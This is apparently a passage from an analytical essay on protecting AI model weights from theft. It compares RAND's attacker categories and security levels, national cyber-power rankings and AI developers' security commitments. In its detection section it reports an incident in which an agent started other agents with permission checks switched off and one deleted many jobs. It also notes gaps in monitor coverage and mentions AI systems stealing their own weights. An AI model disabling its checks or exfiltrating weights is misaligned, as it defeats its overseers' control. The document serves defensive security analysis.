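Criminals who don't fear arrest are a different case, because their only advantage over states is their willingness to act. Lapsus$, for example, could do very little that a major intelligence service could not. The state therefore dominates them in a ranking of ability alone, but may not in one that predicts which attacks will happen, as RAND's scores partly do.

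The third premise is therefore too strong, but it is nearly true for a large class of attackers. A top-priority operation by a leading state probably dominates criminals, activists and lone hackers who start outside the company and have no legal power over it. Most of the attackers a developer notices may well belong to this class.

### Whether a defence against a state covers everyone else

The fourth premise can hold even where the third fails. A lone researcher starts with better access than a leading state, but a company preparing for that state has to assume it may recruit a researcher. If the company makes it impossible for any one researcher to copy the weights, it stops both a recruited researcher and one acting alone.

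This works only if the company prepares for everything the state might do. A security team that hears "state attacker" and thinks of hackers abroad might spend its budget on network defences and leave the researcher's permissions unchanged. That would make theft harder for the state but leave it just as easy for the researcher.

How the defence works also matters. A defence that makes copying impossible will stop attackers regardless of what they are willing to risk, but one that relies on fear of exposure may not. Detailed logs could deter an agency that wants to avoid a diplomatic crisis but have no effect on a teenager who expects the theft to bring fame. The logs would still help the company respond if someone reads them during the theft.

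Preparing for a foreign state, even to SL5, also does not protect a company from a legal order in the country where its machines are. RAND could add the power to issue such orders to the definition of OC5, which would make the fourth premise easier to defend. But OC5 would then describe an attacker with jurisdiction everywhere, which no state has, and companies would have to pay for protection against that attacker.

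### Why RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates

RAND had to fit attackers with very different strengths into one category, OC3, and its scoring method shows how it did so. Experts rated how feasible each technique would be for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), in a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection. If a technique was meant to defeat a particular defence, such as secure hardware, they assumed the company had it.

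Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques. RAND showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where they could discuss the scores together. RAND disregarded estimates contradicted by known attacks. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the final scores are RAND's rough summary of opinion rather than calculated averages. Seeing the provisional scores may also have biased the experts' answers towards those scores.

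OC3's score for each technique is the highest score among its attackers. Suppose a crime syndicate would score 4 for exploiting software flaws and 1 for misusing a permission to read the weights, while an insider would score 1 and 5. OC3 then scores 4 and 5. Any score above 1 is enough to require measures against a technique, so SL3 includes measures against both.

For a company that has finished SL3, this is a good answer to the argument against a single ranking, because the company has prepared for both attackers. RAND also has good reason to treat the two together, because they become more alike as an attack goes on. A hacker who takes over an employee's computer can do much of what the employee can do, so measures against insiders also reduce the danger from hackers who have got that far.

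Nevertheless, capability didn't determine the order here. RAND based the grouping on the comparable cost of defence, so this part of the scale measures what the defender spends. Costs can always be ranked, but two defences that cost the same may protect against different attackers.

Suppose stopping the syndicate and stopping the insider each cost $5 million, and both totals include the same $3 million of measures that work against either attacker. Stopping both then costs $7 million. A company with $5 million can stop only one, and whichever it chooses, it would truthfully report that it had not reached SL3.

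RAND's score table is more informative than the level number because, like a profile, it lists each category's ability with each technique. But a reader can't work out the insider's scores from OC3's combined scores.

### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

The argument for tiers depends most on what leading states can do, but RAND's experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's radio emissions, and direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a large supply that an attacker can draw on at will. If states have such a supply, they are far ahead of other hackers, but if they have only a few good zero-days each, a rich criminal group might not be far behind.

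The disagreement doesn't show that experts have overestimated states, because most major state operations stay secret and people who have seen different secrets will reach different conclusions. RAND thinks its assessments could well be too low, partly because states may have techniques its experts have never heard of. But the published evidence can't establish how large states' lead is, so a company should treat the claim that they dominate all other attackers as an informed judgement.

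### Rankings of national cyber power

There is better public evidence on how states compare with one another. The *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks 30 states on eight objectives that they pursue by cyber means, including foreign intelligence, commercial technology and destructive attacks. Voo and colleagues use 29 indicators to measure capability. They also grade each state's intent to pursue each objective, from its strategies, public statements and known operations. The overall score is

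C₁I₁ + C₂I₂ + … + C₈I₈

where C is the capability score for an objective and I is the intent score. Intent therefore works as a weight, and a state that cares more about an objective gets more credit for the same capability.

This weighting can change a state's rank substantially. Vietnam rose from 20th in 2020 to 8th in 2022 because its intent ranking rose from 16th to 3rd, while its capability ranking stayed steady. In 2020, the Belfer Center published separate indices for capability and intent alongside the combined one. Schneier (2020) reproduced that year's ranking in *Ranking National Cyber Power*. He welcomed the attempt but thought people should argue about its criteria.

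We can test how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each objective by setting intent aside and looking only at capability. Of the eight objectives, foreign intelligence, commercial technology (which includes industrial espionage) and offence seem most relevant to stealing model weights. Offence concerns damage more than theft, but it gives some indication of how capable a state's hackers are. The table gives the ranks of seven of the 30 states.

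| State | Overall rank | Intelligence capability | Commercial capability | Offensive capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Russia | 3 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| South Korea | 7 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| North Korea | 14 | 29 | 30 | 8 |
| Israel | 19 | 5 | 14 | 23 |

The United States ranks first on intelligence, commerce and offence, so it stays first under any weighting. China trails only the United States, except on offence, where it also trails Russia, so it ranks above the other 27 states under any weighting. The order below these two depends heavily on the weights. The United Kingdom outranks Russia on intelligence and commerce, but Russia is far ahead on offence.

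The 30 states make 435 pairs, and in 240 of them, or 55 percent, one state dominates the other on these three objectives. That is slightly above the 50 percent that the earlier model gave for three attributes with a correlation of 0.5. States' capabilities tend to rise together, but not closely enough to produce a single ranking. Intelligence and commerce are strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Offence is much less correlated with either, at 0.40 for intelligence and 0.33 for commerce.

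Even the American lead depends on which objectives we include. China ranks first in capability for domestic surveillance, and the United States ranks 19th. That capability could matter to a developer worried about its own government, though it is irrelevant to a theft from abroad.

The index probably makes capabilities look more closely linked than they are, because Voo and colleagues count some indicators towards several objectives. The data also have serious gaps. Voo and colleagues had to estimate 10 of the 29 capability indicators for North Korea. They ranked it 29th for intelligence, but its hackers have since stolen billions of dollars. Israel ranks 23rd on offence, which is hard to believe and may reflect how little it discloses. Voo and colleagues acknowledge that secretive states will rank too low and that public data can't show how technically complex an attack was.

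The Belfer Center's ranking also excludes non-state actors, so it can't show whether a state dominates a crime syndicate or an employee. It measures national totals, which show little about the team a state would assign to one AI company. The ranking supports a modest version of the case for tiers, in which the United States and China stand above other states and the order of the rest depends on the purpose.

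### Google DeepMind's inference about poor attackers

Google DeepMind used RAND's ranking in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) to decide how well to protect a model that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommended security level 2 on the grounds that people with low to medium resources would gain the most from the model's help and were "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of OC3 groups.

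The inference is sensible if OC3 means ten professionals with $1 million, since a small extremist cell is unlikely to have either. But OC3 also includes insiders, so an extremist who had few resources in the ordinary sense but worked on Google's servers could be an OC3 attacker. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, and RAND describes them as "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

The inference also assumes that the person who misuses the weights is the person who steals them. The LLaMA leak showed that one person with access can make a model available to everyone. Suppose weapon builders have a 0.1 percent chance a year of stealing a model themselves, while other thieves have a 5 percent chance, and one in five of those thieves would publish or sell the weights where weapon builders could get them. The weapon builders would then have a 1 percent chance a year of getting the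 weights through other thieves, ten times their chance of stealing them.

Google DeepMind's reasoning therefore holds under three conditions. The people who would misuse the model must have no access of their own and no realistic way to recruit, deceive or hack someone who has it. Better-equipped thieves must be unlikely to steal the weights and let them spread. And the hacking skill of an OC3 group must remain expensive, which AI agents have made less certain since 2025.

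Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the inference almost word for word but raises the recommendation to "Security Level 2+". The new level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two main kinds of attacker in OC3. These measures include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, tests that imitate well-resourced hackers, and a response team available at all hours.

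The higher standard is a substantial improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed it but noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. However, the added measures may not stop a determined employee. Google DeepMind lists measures to prevent "unilateral access" (access by one person acting alone) only at level 3, which it recommends for models that greatly speed up AI research. Its lists are examples, and the company notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended level.

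The plus sign shows that a ranking is convenient but limited. Google DeepMind could convey most of what it meant by citing SL2, but it had to name particular attackers to explain the rest. The citation is also less precise than it looks, because Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of concrete measures, so an outsider could not check the promise simply by working through RAND's list.

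The same label can also rest on different assumptions about who will attack. Google DeepMind's level 2+ recommendation for weapons rests on who is able to steal the model. It also recommends level 2+ for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but acknowledges that well-resourced states might want those weights. It accepts some risk of theft by attackers whom level 2+ is not designed to stop, because it expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much.

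## Matching security controls to attacker attributes

After deciding which attackers to stop, a company must choose security controls, such as two-person approval or a cap on outgoing data. Most controls increase how much of one attribute an attack path requires. A company can therefore start with the attribute that makes an attacker dangerous and look for controls that act on it.

RAND's benchmarks list controls for each security level. The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the top level in more detail, setting out draft requirements for stopping OC5 operations. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as guarded buildings and chips with built-in protections.

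### Which controls act on which attributes

| Attribute | Main controls | Also help against | May help attackers with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Fast patching; a small attack surface | Persistence | Patience (a backdoored update arrives sooner) |
| Budget | Several independent layers of defence | Skill, persistence | Access (more staff run the layers) |
| Persistence | Alarms and decoy files | Access, skill | Nothing obvious |
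| Access | Two-person approval; interfaces that never release the weights | Skill, when a hacker uses a stolen login | Nothing obvious |
| Patience | Output limits; repeated checks of suppliers | Skill, access | Physical reach (large transfers go by portable drive) |
| Legal reach | Choice of country; divided keys | Access, physical reach | Legal reach in the country chosen instead |
| Physical reach | Guards; chips that respond to tampering | Legal reach | Access (guards and technicians enter the building) |
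| Risk tolerance | Detection; logs that nobody can alter | Access, patience, persistence | Access (some staff can read all the logs) |

### Skill and access

Patching fixes flaws that somebody has already reported, so it mainly stops attackers who rely on known flaws. Reducing the attack surface also works against attackers who can find new ones. Suppose the software that an outsider can reach contains an average of three usable flaws, scattered at random. The chance that it contains none is e⁻³, or 5 percent. If the company removes 90 percent of that software, the average falls to 0.3 and the chance of no flaw rises to 74 percent.

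Installing every update immediately can expose a company to malicious releases. Freund found the XZ backdoor 33 days after its release, so a company that waited two months before installing new releases would have avoided it, but would also have left known flaws unpatched for two months. The company could install security fixes immediately and delay other changes, but an attacker who controls a project can label a malicious change a security fix.

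Two-person approval helps against an employee who already has permission to read the weights, whereas patching does not. In the earlier example, a state had a 33 percent chance of recruiting at least one of the 20 people who could read the weights. If copying the weights takes two people, the state has to recruit two, and its chance falls to 6 percent. If only five people can read the weights, the chance of recruiting two falls to 0.4 percent.

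These figures assume that the second person really checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a similar review that works poorly. Employees approve many of the commands that the company's coding agent proposes, but even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant seem to get past them. Anthropic thinks this is probably because nearly every command is harmless, so employees stop being careful. Requests to use the weights are presumably rarer, but most of them will be harmless too.

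An interface that returns only the results of researchers' experiments doesn't depend on a colleague paying attention. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights, so only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed can run there. They warn about composition attacks, in which a thief combines operations that are each allowed. For example, a researcher who is allowed to request the average of any few hundred weights could in principle reconstruct the whole file by making enough requests. The interface also needs a limit on total output to prevent this.

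### Patience

An output limit slows a thief down. In the earlier example, copying a 2-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second took half a year. But the company can't set the limit below the traffic it needs for its own work. Suppose users need a million tokens a second from the model, at four bytes each. The limit must then allow 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of it would copy 2 terabytes in less than six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from the output. If that reasoning makes up nine tenths of the tokens, the company can cut the limit to 0.4 megabytes a second, and the theft takes 58 days.

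RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would be very harmful to it. The two sides may have had different companies in mind. A company that uses a model only for its own research can set a much tighter limit than one that serves millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly had the first kind of company in mind, since they expect SL5 to be most valuable for protecting models that automate AI research.

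A hacker with administrator rights may be able to lift the limit if it is set in software. Thiergart and colleagues require a cap built into hardware, which would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. But with this cap, staff must carry any larger transfer between sites on encrypted drives, which a burglar or a corrupt courier could take. The encryption would protect the weights only if the key was somewhere else.

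Supplier checks have to be repeated because a patient attacker behaves well at first. The contributor who put a backdoor in XZ Utils in 2024 would have looked helpful in a 2022 review. The draft standard requires continuous assessment of suppliers and their suppliers, and periodic inspection of critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. It also requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a backdoor in one device does not expose the traffic.

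### Legal and physical reach

A company can limit a government's legal reach by choosing where to keep its weights, but any location falls under some government's jurisdiction. Moving the weights from a foreign data centre to the company's home country ends the host government's power over the machines that hold them, but gives the company's own government more power over them.

Dividing the encryption key among people in several countries makes the company less dependent on any one country. The company encrypts the weights and splits the key into n shares, so that any k shares can decrypt the weights and fewer than k reveal nothing. Fewer than k of the people who hold shares should live in any one country. Suppose k is 2 and three people in three different countries each hold a share. A government that compels one holder can't decrypt the weights with that share alone, and the company can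 still decrypt them if it loses a share. If two of the holders live in the same country, its government can decrypt the weights by compelling both.

Dividing the key protects stored weights better than weights in use. A chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building can then try to read them from the chip. The chip has to keep them secret from the machine around it and from anyone who opens it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips don't meet the requirements of SL5, and the chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

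Guards and locked doors only have to delay an intruder until help arrives. The US government standard that Thiergart and colleagues adapt requires a response to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Copying 2 terabytes to a portable drive takes about half an hour, so either response time is short enough to interrupt a burglar. Neither would stop officials whom the operator had let in under a legal order, because nobody would raise the alarm.

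Tamper response still works after the guards have failed or stepped aside. Sensors in the chip detect an attempt to open or alter it, and the chip erases the secrets it holds, whether the person opening it is a thief, a soldier or an official with a warrant. But a saboteur could set off the sensors to stop the model from running, so the company needs a protected backup elsewhere.

### Detection and risk tolerance

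In the earlier rule for when to attack, detection raises q, the chance of identifying the attacker. A crisis that doubled the value of the weights gave the strong agency an expected result of +10, so it attacked. If better logs raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, the agency's expected result falls to −10 and it holds back. The weaker group has much less to lose, so its expected result falls only from +5.5 to +3.5 and it still attacks.

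Against attackers who don't mind being identified, detection helps only if it comes early enough for somebody to interrupt the theft. Decoys, such as fake model weights, can provide an early warning. Employees have no legitimate reason to open one, so any attempt is suspicious. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (2026) includes a non-binding plan from 2024 to install such decoys.

Logs also have to cover what the attacker does. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which they didn't. Anthropic was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone, and an agent that copied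 a file would not have left such obvious damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

Where Anthropic does monitor its agents, coverage varies widely. One monitor checks 25 percent of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor picks at random, an agent that takes 100 actions in that traffic has an 82 percent chance of having none of them checked.

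### What each RAND level adds

| Attribute | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Industry best practice; outside security reviews | Small attack surface; two independent layers | Only approved software runs; four layers | Completely isolated network; eight layers |
| Access | Insiders not covered | Copy-resistant interfaces; approval by several people; insider threat programme | Stricter insider programme; occasional integrity tests of staff | Supervised access for everyone |
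| Patience | Review of suppliers' security | Frequent searches for intruders; suppliers as secure as the company | Output limits in hardware | Very few, highly trusted suppliers |
| Physical reach | Office security | Guarded or locked data centres; sweeps for hidden devices | More guards; encryption of weights in use | Still more guards; routine device inspections |
| Legal reach | None | None | Vetting of investors | No spare way to recover keys |
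| Risk tolerance | Monitoring of network access | Monitoring of sensitive actions; decoys | Logs protected by hardware | No major addition |

RAND does not sort its controls by attacker attribute, so matching the two involves some judgement. Controls for different attributes do first appear at different security levels. SL2 does not cover insiders, SL3 introduces most of the controls on access, and SL4 is the first level with hardware limits on output. A company worried about a patient attacker with modest skill might want the output limits before it finishes SL3.

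The row for legal reach is nearly empty. Vetting investors guards against influence over the company, and if the company has no spare way to recover keys, a government cannot order it to use one. Neither control protects against a government that can give orders to the data centre. RAND's lists of controls for SL3 to SL5 do not mention choosing which country the data centre is in.

The required number of independent layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5. If each layer stops 80 percent of the hackers who reach it, two layers let 4 percent through, four let 0.16 percent through, and eight let fewer than one in 100,000 through. This calculation does not apply to an employee who is authorized to pass through every layer.

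The draft SL5 standard deals with such employees by sorting every job into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. At least one person at that level must help approve any operation on the weights. The company rechecks staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

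Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a leading state's agents, and say that companies may need government help. But using that help to keep out foreign agents could give the home government more influence over the company, because that government would help decide who may work with the weights. Their draft does not address this possibility. It also does not yet include controls specific to AI systems that try to steal their own weights, which they call a distinct form of insider threat. Many of the draft's other controls would also apply to such systems.

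### Two firms at the same level

Suppose two AI firms have completed SL2 and can each spend $3 million this year, but finishing SL3 would cost $10 million. For $3 million, a firm can either harden its internet-facing systems, which stops a criminal group, or buy an interface with two-person approval, which stops any employee acting alone. In a given year, each employee who can read the weights has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them, and the criminal group has a 4 percent chance of stealing them from each firm.

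| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who can read the weights | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of theft by an employee | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of theft by the criminal group | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of any theft now | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Chance after hardening | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance after buying the interface | 4% | 4% |

Firm A should buy the interface and firm B should harden its systems. Firm A will then stop a lone employee but not the criminal group, and firm B will stop the group but not the employee. Both will still report SL2, although firm A's remaining risk is eight times firm B's.

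Firm A may have a cheaper option. If it cut the number of employees who can read the weights from 100 to 5, it could spend its $3 million on hardening and end the year with the same 0.5 percent risk as firm B. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

### Separate levels in industrial security

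Industrial security offers a precedent for reporting such differences. ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for protecting the control systems of factories, power plants and similar sites. It has security levels from 0 to 4, but an operator can record a level for each of seven areas instead of one for the whole system:

1. identifying users and devices
2. controlling what they may do
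3. protecting the system from unauthorised changes
4. keeping data confidential
5. restricting the flow of data
6. responding to incidents in time
7. keeping the system available

A water plant might set its target at (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3), because its sensor readings are not secret but a shutdown would be dangerous. A drug factory with a secret recipe might choose 3 for confidentiality and 2 for availability. The water plant's target is higher for availability and the drug factory's is higher for confidentiality, so neither ranks above the other overall, and the same can be true of two attackers.

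The standards also distinguish between an operator's target level, the level it has achieved, and the level a product is capable of. An operator can subtract the achieved list from the target list to see where the gaps are. With a single number, the operator would learn only that a gap existed.

ISA/IEC 62443 is a much better precedent for describing defences than for describing attackers. It defines levels 1 to 4 by a single ranking of threats, from accidental misuse to attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation. These qualities rise together, as they mostly do in RAND's categories. Its seven areas don't include legal reach. A version for AI weights would need different areas and a separate description of the attackers.

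### Adding an attacker profile to a level

A company could keep RAND's level as a summary and add a short statement of which attackers it does and does not expect to stop. The two firms might publish the following after their purchases.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Level completed | SL2 | SL2 |
| Criminal group of ten | Out of scope | In scope |
| One employee with permission to read the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
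| Two such employees working together | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Government of the country that hosts the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |

A reader could now see which firm was more exposed to insiders. The statement would also be easier to test than a general promise. Firm A could give a trusted tester an ordinary researcher's permissions and ask them to copy the weights. RAND's SL4 controls include attempts to extract the weights. If the tester succeeds, the statement is false, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it is true. Hired testers can imitate an employee or a criminal group fairly well, but not a state whose best methods are secret.

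The main drawback of profiles is complexity. Eight attributes with three grades each allow 6,561 profiles, too many for a government to write rules for each one. It could instead define perhaps half a dozen standard attackers, such as a lone employee, a criminal group and a host government, and require every company to say whether its security controls are meant to stop each of them. Companies could then be compared, but an unusual attacker might still fit none of the descriptions.

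Publishing weaknesses also helps attackers. The August risk report lists ten of Anthropic's security controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them and, according to ai.rud.is, did not say which six. A company could publish the list of attackers and show the supporting details only to auditors or a government agency, but the public would then have to trust their review.

### What companies now promise about insiders

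Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" partly follows this scheme, since it adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to a RAND level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls that meet a "High standard" for models with high capability in areas such as biology and hacking. It instead describes that standard by type of control, such as limited access rights and several layers of defence, so it is hard to tell from the framework which insiders OpenAI expects to stop.

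Anthropic comes closest to the mixed scheme. Its ASL-3 standard works like a level, and the company also lists attackers that the standard does not cover. The February risk report says that the protections are for "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". It keeps the 2025 exclusions, including the one for sophisticated insiders.

The definition of those insiders is still unclear. Karnofsky said in 2025 that the next version of the policy should explain what access to "systems that process model weights" meant, but Anthropic used the same phrase in February 2026 without explaining it. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to such systems, as if these were separate groups. Another defines sophisticated insiders as people who have that access or can request it temporarily. A skilled hacker on the staff who can't get such access is in scope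 under the second definition, but may not be under the first.

Anthropic may protect the weights against insiders better than it promises to. Six of the ten controls in the February report, including physical security keys and a ban on unapproved software, mainly stop outsiders who use malware or stolen logins. But another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and one prevents anybody from saving weights to storage outside the company's control. Both should hinder an employee whom the promise doesn't cover. None of the ten mainly addresses physical or legal reach, although Anthropic says it considered physical attacks when it planned its defences.

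The exclusions had not changed by August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of vulnerabilities. It also expected the problem to get harder, partly because its weights are spreading to new data centres with uneven security, and partly because better defences against other kinds of misuse make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

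Anthropic's plans for stronger security are not firm commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But since February 2026 it has treated RAND's SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It has also set non-binding goals. One is to run ambitious research projects on security against the strongest attackers, which Anthropic reported launching by April. Another, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Achieving this second goal should help Anthropic catch the insiders whom its ASL-3 promise leaves out.

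Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside reviewer checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. The February policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model far more capable than today's requirements demand. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review.
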